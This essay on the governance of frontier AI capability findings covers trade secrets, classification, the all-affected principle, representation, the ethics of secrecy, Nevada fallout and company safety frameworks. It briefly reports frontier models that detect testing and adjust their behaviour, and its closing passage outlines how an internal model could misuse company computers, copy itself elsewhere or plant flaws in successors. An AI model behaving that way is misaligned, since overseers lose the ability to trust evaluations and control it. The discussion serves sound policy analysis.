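# Public and Private Decisions About Frontier AI Risk

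## Who decides, who bears the risk, and what is kept secret

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build such models and test each new one before selling access to it. Some tests check for abilities that affect safety or security, such as finding unknown flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. A capability finding is a test result showing that a model has such an ability.

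A capability finding usually starts as an internal record at one company. A few executives, and later perhaps a few officials, decide what to do about it. The affected people are all those whose life, safety, money or rights the decision puts at risk, whether or not they are citizens of the country or customers of the company. They can far outnumber the people who decide, and most of them will not know that there was a decision to make.

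### The decisions at stake

The choices that follow from a finding, or that come before it, are mainly these:

- whether to train a more capable model at all, or to continue a training run after an alarming result;
- whether to use the model internally, where staff can set it to work on the company's own code and research before any outsider has access;
- whether to release it to the general public, either as a service or as downloadable files that nobody can recall;
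- whether to restrict it, by blocking some uses or by giving it only to trusted partners, the organisations that receive a model before the public does;
- whether to warn, and whom: the makers of a vulnerable product, a government, the hospitals and banks that run the product, or everybody;
- whether to stay silent, for a week or for good.

In the United States, the company makes most of these choices. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), says that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must determine the rules. Yet it would leave the decision to release with the developer. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but could not block their release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response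 to them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this arrangement, though it also concedes that governments need a better view of what happens before release, including "highly capable internal deployments".

### Four reasons a fact may stay hidden

Information that people outside the company cannot see is usually not classified, though they often call all of it that. The difference matters because different people have the power to disclose classified information and other secrets.

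Under the U.S. Code, business information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others do not know it. The company decides what to keep secret without needing an official's approval, and it can end the secrecy at any time by publishing. It is doubtful whether every alarming test result has the required economic value, but an outsider cannot easily dispute the status of a document they have never seen. Another part of the U.S. Code exempts otherwise lawful government activity from the ban on taking or disclosing trade secrets. ACC Docket's *Preparing for Life Under the New US and European Trade Secret Laws* explains that whistleblowers also have immunity when they disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials in order to report a suspected violation of law. This may give little protection to an employee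 worried about a capability finding, since a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law, and a confidential report to an official does not inform the public.

A non-disclosure agreement is a contract in which someone, such as an outside tester, a business partner or a departing employee, promises not to pass on what they learn. The promise binds only the people who made it, and the party that asked for it can release them. Governments accept such terms too. Executive Order 14409, which the White House published in June 2026 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for federal agencies to see certain models early, subject to nondisclosure requirements.

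Some government material is unpublished but not secret by law, such as draft evaluations, emails and notes of a meeting with a company. The agency that holds this material controls it, and the agency's leaders can ordinarily publish it unless a contract or a law protecting business information prohibits that. A court can sometimes order its release under freedom of information law.

Classification is the only one of the four that rests on a formal finding of danger to the nation. The governing rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in December 2009 and which the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* sets out in full. Four conditions must hold together:

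1. An official with "original classification authority" makes the decision. The President, the Vice President and agency heads have this authority, as do officials to whom they delegate it in writing.
2. The government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories. Cryptology is in one of them, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security are in another.
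4. The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

A result that a company obtains with its own staff and computers does not meet the ownership condition merely because it is dangerous, but the government's own measurement of the same model can easily meet it.

The Obama White House's order on classification bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or error, prevent embarrassment, or restrain competition. The official who classified something can declassify it, as can that official's successor or supervisor, or someone with delegated authority. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors the classification system, can require an agency to declassify material that breaks the rules, though the agency can appeal to the President. In exceptional cases,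 an agency may also disclose properly classified information if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage. This is at the agency's discretion, and the order gives nobody a right to have a court review the decision. People with authorised access to the information may challenge its classification internally. *Exemption 1*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes one outside check. An agency that refuses a records request because the information is classified may withhold only what is "in fact properly classified".

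Several kinds of secrecy can apply to a single finding. The company may treat its test results as a trade secret, the agency may hold a copy under a non-disclosure agreement, and the threshold the agency measured the model against may be classified. The company can choose to publish its results but has no power to publish the threshold. Even if an official declassifies the threshold, the agency remains bound by the non-disclosure agreement.

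### Who ought to have a say

The idea that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it goes back to a maxim of Roman law, according to Fung and Gray in *The All-Affected Principle*. They credit its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion available, but he was uneasy about it almost immediately. A Latin American friend had suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections, and Dahl could not quite dismiss the idea.

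Robert Goodin's 2007 paper "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" makes the argument that later writers have had to answer. Lagerspetz (2015) reconstructs it in steps in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, and a choice about an AI model can illustrate them. Suppose a company must either release a model that finds software flaws or hold it back. If the company releases the model, criminals may use it to attack a hospital, and the patients suffer. If the company holds it back, a small bank that would have used it to repair its systems stays exposed, and the bank's customers suffer. Now suppose that only the people whom the decision *actually* affects may take part. Then the patients have a say if the company releases the model, and the customers have a say if it doesn't. Nobody can tell which group to consult until the decision has been made, so the rule is useless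 for choosing who should make it.

Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom the decision could *possibly* affect. This brings in both groups, but also a great many other people, because the time and money spent on one purpose could have been spent on another, and almost anyone might have gained from a different choice. Goodin accepted that this would in principle mean giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He knew this was impractical, and suggested as a second best that international law might let people claim compensation for harm caused by others' decisions.

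Lagerspetz thinks the conclusion defeats the principle's purpose. People turned to the principle to set the boundary of a decision-making group, and it sets no boundary if it includes everybody. If the whole world cannot vote, the nation is not necessarily the next best group, because the reasons against a world vote may also count against a national one.

Others have tried to narrow the principle. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would include people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. Mark Warren's chapter *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) bases a person's claim to be included on essential interests in developing and governing their own life. The claim grows stronger the more a decision affects those interests, so being unable to get a cinema ticket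 counts for almost nothing. Warren also denies that every claim must be a claim to vote. Fung and Gray list several weaker forms of influence, including standing to speak and a legal duty on the decision-maker to review the effects on other people. Most contributors to their volume apply the principle to companies as well as governments.

The main alternative is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people bound by the decider's laws. It is simpler and matches how countries extended the vote, but it fits an AI company badly because a company makes no laws for the public. Someone harmed by the company's decision would have a claim only on the government that could regulate the company, and only if that government's laws bind them. Warren objects on similar grounds that the principle leaves out much of what now shapes people's lives across borders. The principle may also be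 broader than it looks. States prosecute foreigners for some acts committed abroad, such as terrorism and counterfeiting, so Goodin concludes in a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) that many foreigners would get a vote under this principle too, at least on those laws.

Another answer is to keep the same group of deciders but limit what it may do to others. Saunders argues for this in *Defining the demos*, by analogy with the rule that people may run their own lives as long as they do not injure anyone else.

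The objection that nearly everyone is affected by nearly everything seems decisive against a vote on each model release, but it is much weaker against a right to a warning, a hearing or an explanation. Some AI decisions also affect nearly everyone directly. For example, a weakness in widely used encryption puts anyone with a bank account or a medical file at risk. As Lagerspetz notes, standard accounts of causation do not count failures to act as causes, so a strict causal test of who is "affected" could miss people who are harmed because nobody warned them.

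### What it means to represent someone

If millions of people cannot take part themselves, someone might represent them. The usual starting point for thinking about representation is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises. Pitkin distinguished several meanings of the word, and a person can be a representative in one sense without being one in the others.

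Pitkin described several senses of representation. Authorisation means that the people represented gave the representative the position, typically by election, and accountability means that the representative must answer to them afterwards. Descriptive representation means sharing a group's background, experience or interests, while substantive representation means acting in the group's interest. In symbolic representation, a figure stands for a people, as a monarch might, but this sense matters little to the governance of AI.

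The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguished two senses of accountability. It can mean explaining what one did and why, or facing a penalty, such as losing office. Mansbridge doubted that penalties are the main reason representatives act as voters want, because voters cannot watch them closely enough. It may be more efficient for voters to choose someone who already wants what they want, and then to expect explanations. Secrecy makes that choice more important because it weakens the threat of a penalty and limits the explanations.

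A person or organization can represent a group without being elected. The philosopher Wendy Salkin describes how an audience can make someone an informal representative merely by treating them as the voice of a group. For example, officials might invite a charity to a meeting to speak for patients who may never have heard of it.

Pitkin added that a representative need not do what people ask, but the people's wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant". People who do not know about a danger can hardly form wishes about it, though they may still have general ones, such as wanting someone to tell them when their medical records are at risk.

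### A patient and an encryption flaw

In a hypothetical case, a small rural hospital in the United States sends a patient's test results and psychiatric notes to specialists and insurers over the internet, encrypted so that eavesdroppers cannot read them. A company then discovers that its unreleased model may be able to break that encryption. (In reality, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced in December 2026 that their models had found weaknesses in encryption.) The patient cannot fix the flaw, or replace a medical history the way a bank replaces a stolen card. A later fix will not protect any encrypted records that someone has already intercepted and stored.

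Several people now have decisions to make.

| Who decides | What they decide | Did the patient choose them? | Can the patient question them? | Can the patient remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's executives and board | Whether to keep using the model, release it, or warn anyone | No | Only by writing to them; they need not reply | No |
| The director of the National Security Agency | Whether the model's cyber abilities pass the classified threshold in the June 2026 order | No; the President nominates the director | Hardly, since the threshold is secret | No, except by way of the President |
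| The President and members of Congress | What the law requires of companies and agencies | Yes, with one vote among millions | Yes, though they may be unable to answer | At an election |
| The hospital's managers | Which software to buy and how fast to replace it | Perhaps, if there was another hospital nearby | Yes | No, but the patient can go elsewhere |

The patient has the most influence over people who are likely to know the least about the flaw. The hospital's managers will answer questions about privacy, but they may learn of the flaw only when the public does. Switching hospitals would help little if the new one uses the same encryption. Members of Congress represent the patient most fully, because voters elect them and can remove them. But voters who don't know that the flaw is being kept secret can't punish a member for tolerating the secrecy.

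The company's staff might still delay the release and work with software makers to replace the weak encryption. They would then be acting in the patient's interest, in Pitkin's substantive sense, but without the patient's authority and without having to answer to the patient. If they chose to protect a product launch instead, the patient could not tell until the harm appeared. The June 2026 order names rural hospitals among the bodies that agencies should help to obtain cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. This would give the hospital better defences, but the order gives the patient no right to know why the hospital needs them.

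A patient in Nairobi whose clinic uses the same encryption runs the same risk but cannot vote for the President or Congress. These are the only decision-makers in the table whom the American patient can help vote out of office.

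## When secrecy about a public danger can be justified

Few people object when the police keep the date of a raid secret, but hiding a danger from the people it threatens is harder to defend, because they lose the chance to protect themselves or to object. Those who defend it usually argue that openness would do more harm than secrecy, or that the public could not use the information well.

### The case for deciding in private

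Suppose a test shows that a model can work out how to change a virus so that existing vaccines no longer stop it. If the company publishes its full report, a malicious reader learns that this is possible, which model can do it and roughly what to ask. Most other readers can do nothing with the news, because there is no new vaccine to take. The company can publish later, but it cannot withdraw a report that people have already copied. Waiting therefore looks safer, as long as nothing irreversible happens to the public in the meantime. The case for secrecy is weaker when people can act on a warning, for example by installing a fix for a software flaw.

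Publication can also reveal what a government can detect. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. If officials had announced what they knew, Japan could have changed its codes. Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, uses the case to show why a democracy may need to protect its intelligence sources and methods. An agency that watches for misuse of AI has a similar problem, since attackers could use a list of what it detects to work out what it misses. But Chinen finds this argument for secrecy unconvincing in many cases, because some methods are already common knowledge, and protecting a method is worth no more than the intelligence it produces, which may have little influence on policy.

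A detailed test report may show rivals how a developer trained its model, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) lists trade secrets among the usual grounds for refusing a records request. Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason on its own for hiding a danger, because it serves the company's interests at the public's risk. The case for secrecy is stronger if disclosure would lead the company to look less hard for dangers. Civil servants who expect the public to read their files may talk instead of writing things down, and a company could likewise decide not to run a test whose results might be awkward.

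Experts may also speak more frankly without an audience. An engineer who thinks a colleague designed a safety test badly will probably say so more readily in a small meeting than at a televised hearing. An audience makes it harder to admit a mistake or change position, according to an Independent Institute review of Brian Kogelmann's work. In *Secret Government*, Kogelmann argues that legislators should deliberate behind closed doors, but only if outside mechanisms hold them to account and a special method is used to choose who takes part. A company's safety committee can easily meet in private without meeting either condition.

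Another argument for secrecy is that most people lack the knowledge to judge a capability finding and the time to acquire it. They would need to know what the test measured, how hard the task was and what an attacker would still need. Without that knowledge, they may panic over a harmless result or ignore a serious one. If so, publication does all the harm described above and brings few of the benefits. Robert Dahl wrote in 1953 that "the political processes of democracy do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy, though he did not conclude that experts should take over (excerpted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016).

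### Dahl on experts and risk

Dahl answered the argument from competence in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). Guardianship is the idea, from Plato's *Republic*, that a small, specially qualified minority should rule. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture adapted from the book, Dahl (1985) treats nuclear weapons as the strongest case for guardianship, because few subjects are as complex and none could affect more people. A true guardian would need moral knowledge of what the public good is, technical knowledge of how to reach it, and the will to pursue it.

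Dahl begins with the moral questions that nuclear policymakers must settle, including whether a country may threaten a war that it would be monstrous to start, which targets are permissible, and whether surrender could ever be better than fighting on. Weapons scientists and generals have no special training in such questions, and he suspects their work may even dull their moral sense. A sensible policy requires technical knowledge, but that knowledge cannot answer the moral questions.

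Dahl next questions the technical knowledge itself. Specialists know one subject and are necessarily ignorant of others, and no science combines all the knowledge a ruler needs. Dahl suggests testing anyone who claims to have such a science by asking for policies in a dozen fields and letting experts in each field examine them. Specialists also depend on untested assumptions about how the world works. American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. As late as 1982, the warning centre for North American air defence lacked a reliable emergency power supply.

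The most important step in Dahl's argument for AI is about risk. He borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. Another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so comparing the averages doesn't settle the choice. Most people pick the first programme, but they pick the second when the same options are worded differently, and sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones. Real decisions are harder because nobody knows the probabilities. Dahl imagines one strategy that would probably prevent nuclear war but would kill almost every American if it failed, and another that is much less likely to prevent war but would leave about three-quarters of the population alive.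 He concludes that there is no "expert" answer to such a choice.

An AI evaluator is in the same position. Suppose the evaluator estimates that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a major attack on hospitals from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, but would also help thousands of small firms repair their software. The evaluator can make this estimate better than a patient can, but has no special authority to say that patients should accept the extra risk for the firms' benefit. By Dahl's argument, competence in testing is no reason to leave the public out of this part of the decision, although the argument does not show that the public would choose more wisely.

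A defender of closed decisions can reply that voters are free to delegate, much as a patient lets a surgeon decide where to cut. Dahl accepts this but objects to giving authority away permanently, as people do under guardianship, where they can recover it only by revolution. American nuclear officials were delegates in his sense because they remained under some political control.

The reply works only if voters have delegated the decision and can take it back. Secrecy weakens the second condition, because people who cannot see how someone is using a power have little reason to withdraw it. Chinen adds that the more authority people hand over, the more they need understandable reasons for its use. An AI company also has trouble meeting the first condition. Congress can delegate a decision to an agency by law, but nobody elected the company, and buying a subscription hardly authorises it to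 put third parties at risk. One country's voters also cannot delegate on behalf of another's. According to *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because its electorate leaves out most of the people the weapons could hit.

### What citizens could approve in advance

Even if secrecy is useful, it may not be legitimate. The Blog of the APA (2026) asks whether necessity is enough to justify secrecy when it stops citizens from being co-authors of the policies they live under. Several philosophers have looked for a way to let the public judge the reasons for a secret without revealing it.

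Immanuel Kant proposed a test for secrecy in 1795. He wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. The test applies to the principle, so details can stay secret. Police can announce that they sometimes raid criminals without notice, even though announcing the time and place of a particular raid would defeat it. Allowing secret details weakens the test, because an official can make almost any secret pass by describing it vaguely enough. Passing also proves little, because a tyrant whom nobody can resist could announce a cruel policy and still carry it out.

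The philosopher David Luban suggested a revision, which the *Publicity* entry endorses. If announcing a principle would defeat its purpose, that is a sign of injustice only when the people who would resist have good moral grounds for doing so. A company that announced it hides dangers whenever the news might hurt sales would lose customers, and they would be right to leave. It could announce that it withholds instructions for attacks, since attackers would have no good moral grounds for objecting.

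Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who judged acts by their consequences, took nearly the opposite view from Kant. He thought an act could be right if done secretly even when it would be wrong if done openly, for example because other people would copy it. He added that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. His position may be consistent, but an official who held it could never ask the public to agree with it.

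Jeremy Bentham, also a utilitarian, was much friendlier to openness, but he favoured secret ballots because an open vote could expose voters to pressure from interests opposed to the public's. The same reasoning would justify secrecy that protects a government tester from a company's lobbyists, but not secrecy that protects the company from the public. Bentham also argued that secrets should expire, because the harm from publication ends at some point while the benefit of public scrutiny never does. He admitted that defence and foreign relations hardly allow a fixed limit, and governments now put much of their AI testing under those headings.

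Dennis Thompson's "Democratic Secrecy" (1999) begins with the dilemma that citizens cannot evaluate some policies in public without defeating their purpose. He proposes that the public instead debate which kinds of thing officials may keep secret and why. He and Amy Gutmann had already set conditions for such secrecy in a 1996 book. Under those conditions, officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that the details are secret. Citizens should be able to decide in advance whether the policy is justified, and to review the details after officials have carried it out.

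Thompson, quoted in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), thought that citizens might well consent to some secret policies if they had the opportunity. Imagined consent is weak evidence, because the person imagining it usually wants the answer to be yes. An actual vote or public consultation on the general policy is much better evidence. The paper also warns campaigners that the appeals to human rights and to citizenship that support access to government information limit that access too, and so leave room for some secrets.

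### Deep and shallow secrets

People cannot approve a secret in advance, or challenge it later, unless they know it exists. In 1988 the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished between shallow and deep secrets. If a worker knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her, but not what was said, the secret is shallow. If she does not know the meeting took place, the secret is deep, and vigilance will not help her. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) applied the idea to governments and replaced the two categories with a scale. A secret's depth depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they find out.

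His example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few people in the White House know, everyone involved has similar training and loyalties. Telling several Justice Department lawyers adds few people, but their main job is to enforce the law, and they may try to stop the plot. Similarly, a finding known only to six managers is a deeper secret than one known only to three managers, an outside tester, a government official and a director who has no stake in the launch.

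Pozen concludes that there are many good arguments for keeping secrets, but that deep secrets are much harder to justify. One remedy he proposes is to require officials to disclose that they are keeping a secret, but not what it is. This has a practical benefit as well as a moral one. *What Is Deep Secrecy* (Unredacted, 2010) points out that people can hardly use freedom of information law to request a record they have never heard of. Pozen also says that a government owes less disclosure to foreigners than to its own citizens, even when the secret harms the foreigners more. On that view, many of the people affected by an AI model sold worldwide would have only a weak claim to disclosure.

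An organization that keeps only shallow secrets may still be behaving badly. Condon warns that shallow secrets, too, can conceal illegal acts, and that scholars have paid too little attention to such cases. A company can announce that it ran safety tests but hide that its model failed them.

### Sagar's doubts about overseers

The political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that any of this can be enforced. In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), he examines three ways to police secrets and finds the same fault in each.

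Transparency rules require someone to judge how much harm a disclosure would do. Only the executive has the information to make that judgment, and the executive is the party under suspicion. Gutmann and Thompson's conditions have the same problem. Giving reasons for a secret can itself reveal something, and the executive again decides how much to reveal, so citizens who insist on reasons may get only very general ones.

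The second method is to let legislators or judges see the secrets. Sagar thinks this moves the danger of abuse without removing it. The public cannot see what the overseers do either, and overseers from the president's party may protect the president, while those from the other party may use the secrets for partisan attacks. Overseers may also see very little. For example, most members of the Senate's intelligence committee learned from the press that President George W. Bush had authorised wiretapping without warrants. The law professor Ashley Deeks thinks oversight is even harder when a secret decision relies on AI that its users cannot fully explain.

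That leaves review after the event, which was Bentham's hope. But officials can destroy records, and a later government may have its own reasons to keep the rest closed. Even an honest review may come too late to prevent the damage.

Sagar's remaining option is leaks. He argues in his 2013 book that an official may break the law to disclose a secret if the disclosure reveals an abuse of public authority, rests on clear evidence, does not threaten public safety disproportionately, is as narrow as possible and is made openly. He calls this bitter medicine because the public can never be sure which leaks to believe. The first condition fits AI companies poorly because they are private and hold no public authority to abuse.

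In *Secrets and Leaks*, a review of Sagar's book, Aftergood (2014) thinks Sagar gives up on reform too soon. Between 1996 and 2012, a panel inside the executive branch overturned agencies' classification decisions completely in 27% of the cases it reviewed and partly in another 41%. Congress forced the release of millions of pages about the assassination of President Kennedy, often over agencies' objections. This is good evidence that insiders sometimes correct other insiders. It is weaker evidence about deep secrets, because somebody has to know a document exists before they can appeal its classification. The panel also has no power over what a company chooses not to publish.

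### A secret test, a secret threshold and a secret rulebook

Whether these ideas justify secrecy depends on which part of the testing process is secret. The test is the set of questions and methods that evaluators use. The threshold is the result at which a company or government must act. The rulebook specifies who must submit a model, who tests it and what happens if it crosses the threshold.

| | Test | Threshold | Rulebook |
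|---|---|---|---|
| Would announcing the reason for secrecy defeat its purpose? | No. Developers could train a model on questions they had seen | No. Developers could aim just below a known line | Probably not, but good reasons are hard to find if developers already know the rules |
| When does publication stop being harmful? | When evaluators retire the questions | When models above the line are common | Most of it may be harmless from the start |
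| Could citizens approve the secrecy in advance? | Probably, as they accept secret exam papers | Perhaps, if they know what harm the line should prevent | Hardly, since the rules are what they need to judge |
| Do outsiders know that there is a secret? | Only if someone announces the test | In the United States, yes, because the June 2026 order mentions the classified process | Only if officials admit that it exists |
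| Who could catch an abuse? | A second evaluator with access to the model | Only someone who knows both the line and the results | Only someone who knows the rules and can watch officials apply them |

The strongest case for secrecy is for a test's questions and any dangerous answers. It does not extend to the fact that a test took place, its subject or whether the model gave cause for concern. Even publishing everything would not settle whether a model is dangerous. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, contrasts a commercial tool that US courts use in sentencing, which statisticians could assess if its owner disclosed how it works, with recent frontier models that detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. Published test results for such models may be wrong.

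Setting a threshold involves two decisions, which Dahl's argument helps to separate. The first is how to measure a model's ability, which is technical and may need to be kept secret. The second is how much danger other people should accept before anyone steps in. A government could classify the measurements and still publish the second decision in plain words, for instance by saying it will act if a model would let an amateur shut down a hospital network. If it classifies both, citizens cannot tell whether officials are cautious or reckless, or whether they changed the threshold for a favoured company.

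Secrecy is hardest to justify for the rules themselves. Woods (2018), in *The Transparency Tax*, finds that the public can demand maximal openness about the law's obligations with little downside. When Semafor reported that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for evaluating models, it noted that drug approval and car safety tests are not secret. The same article argued that early knowledge of a model could help the government with cyberattack and defence, and that the government would want to keep this knowledge private. That is a reason to hide what officials learn from a model, but it does little to justify hiding the rules on who has to submit one.

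### Fallout from the Nevada tests

The United States has asked people before to trust officials about a danger they could not measure themselves. Between 1951 and 1962, it exploded about 100 nuclear devices above ground at a site in Nevada. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, was also responsible for reassuring people living downwind. In a 1957 booklet, the commission told them that the best thing they could do was not to worry about fallout.

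In May 1953, fallout from a nuclear test in Nevada fell heavily on St George, Utah. Officials told residents to stay indoors for a few hours but gave families no general warning about milk. Cows ate contaminated grass, and children drank milk containing radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid. This iodine has a half-life of eight days, so only about 3% remains after 40 days. Families could have avoided much of the dose by using powdered or stored milk for a few weeks. The Atomic Energy Commission did give makers of photographic film advance information about fallout, because it could spoil their products. Scientists at the National Cancer Institute later estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests would cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers across the country, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000.

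In 1984 a federal judge found that the government had negligently failed to warn people about the fallout, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987 because the law protects officials' policy judgments from such claims. Congress apologised in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 and offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties of Utah, Nevada and Arizona and later developed one of the listed diseases. They did not have to prove that fallout had caused their illness. The programme lapsed in 2024. In July 2025 Congress revived it until the end of 2027, doubled the payment to $100,000 and extended it to more places, including New Mexico, where the first atomic bomb had exploded 80 years earlier.

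By Pozen's measures, this was a fairly shallow secret. People could see the flashes from Las Vegas and knew fallout existed, but they did not know the doses or how unsure the experts were, and official reassurance gave them less reason to ask. Specialists decided how much risk other people's children should run, as Dahl feared, and the remedy came after many victims had died, as Sagar feared.

The Nevada case may not carry over to AI, mainly because a warning about a model's abilities can help an attacker, whereas the Soviet Union would have learned almost nothing about building a bomb from a warning about milk. The people at risk from AI may also have no protection as simple as switching to powdered milk. In Nevada the government was causing the harm itself, but a company that finds a dangerous ability may be trying to stop somebody else from using it.

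Other differences make secrecy about AI more worrying. Scientists outside the government could measure fallout in soil, milk and children's teeth, but outside researchers cannot examine a model that a company has not released. Compensating victims would also be harder. Congress could identify the downwind residents by where and when they had lived, but a patient whose medical records turn up for sale may never learn whether the thief used an AI model.

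## How an AI company decides behind closed doors

People outside an AI company usually depend on the company to find a dangerous ability, judge it and tell them about it. The largest developers have published their procedures in documents called frontier safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists what these documents share, such as conditions for halting development, a schedule for testing and some form of internal and external oversight. No two frameworks are the same, and each company can rewrite its own.

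### From a test result to a decision

If an OpenAI model still in training used a previously unknown software flaw to break into a copy of a hospital's computer network during a test, staff would first have to judge how strongly the result indicated real danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, describes automated tests whose scores serve as a proxy for real danger. These tests can help rule out a danger but cannot confirm one. Experts may then probe the model by hand, and outside evaluators may run longer tests. OpenAI treats each result as the least the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. Outsiders see nothing at this stage unless the company invites them, which it says it may do but does not promise.

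Staff then compare the result with the company's risk threshold. OpenAI's legal framework has three tiers for cyber attacks. A model in the middle tier can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the top tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The hospital result could belong in either tier, depending on how good the hospital's defences were and whether the model could do the same elsewhere. OpenAI calls the final classification a "holistic judgment", and it has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it could not rule out that the model was.

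OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's broader set of rules, has requirements for models at two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

For the hospital finding, the safeguards might include refusing requests for attacks or giving the model only to vetted users. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that staff describe the safeguards in a report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads it alongside a report on the model's capabilities, estimates the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A Safety and Security Committee of the board oversees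 these decisions, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release. The public normally gets a summary when the model comes out, after the company has made these decisions.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, staff draft a Risk Report every three to six months on the company's released models and some unreleased ones. Colleagues criticise the draft, and Anthropic usually asks outside experts to do the same. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to choose some of its directors, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim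 that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from everyone else's.

At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full report. The company may remove details from the public version for legal, commercial, safety, privacy or other reasons. It has promised to disclose each removal and to try to justify it briefly.

The executives would have no published threshold to compare the hospital finding with, because none of the policy's four thresholds covers people using a model to break into computers. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and one concerns automated research.

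The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set thresholds called critical capability levels, including for cyber attacks. When a test gave early warning that a model was nearing a level, staff would draw up a response plan for internal councils to approve. If a model reached a level and posed a serious risk that the company had not dealt with, Google DeepMind aimed to share information with governments, but it made no similar promise to the public.

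### Who can move the thresholds

Anthropic's threshold for automated research leaves a lot of room for judgment. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research roughly doubles the speed of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, progress normally multiplies the effective scale of models by 9 in a year, so two years' progress in one would multiply it by 81. But nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without AI's help. In July 2026 Anthropic decided, in one doubtful case, that a model would not cross the threshold if it kept progress steady when progress would otherwise have slowed. In February, Anthropic (2026) had written that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier form of this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

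The company made a larger change later that month. Its previous policy had committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops, the least careful ones may set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy institute GovAI, says that honesty about such constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

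OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). That month, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written news summary, reported that the company had dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and given its duties to other groups.

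Companies have good reasons to revise their rules because the technology changes so fast, and Anthropic publishes a log of its revisions. But whoever writes the rules also decides which harms count. OpenAI's legal framework gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as examples of severe harm. A break-in that exposed the psychiatric notes of every patient at a rural hospital would probably fall well short of both figures. OpenAI cannot determine by testing whether those patients' loss is too small to matter, and Dahl thought experts had no special authority to answer that kind of question.

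### Unreleased models in internal use

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) explains why a company might do this: a model that speeds up research is worth more to its owner if competitors cannot buy it. The essay warns that someone may steal the model, or that the model may misbehave because an intruder has tampered with it or its training has gone wrong. An internal model may have access to the company's code and to the systems that train its successors. Without customers to notice, it could use the company's computers for unapproved purposes, copy itself elsewhere or pass hidden flaws on to the next model.

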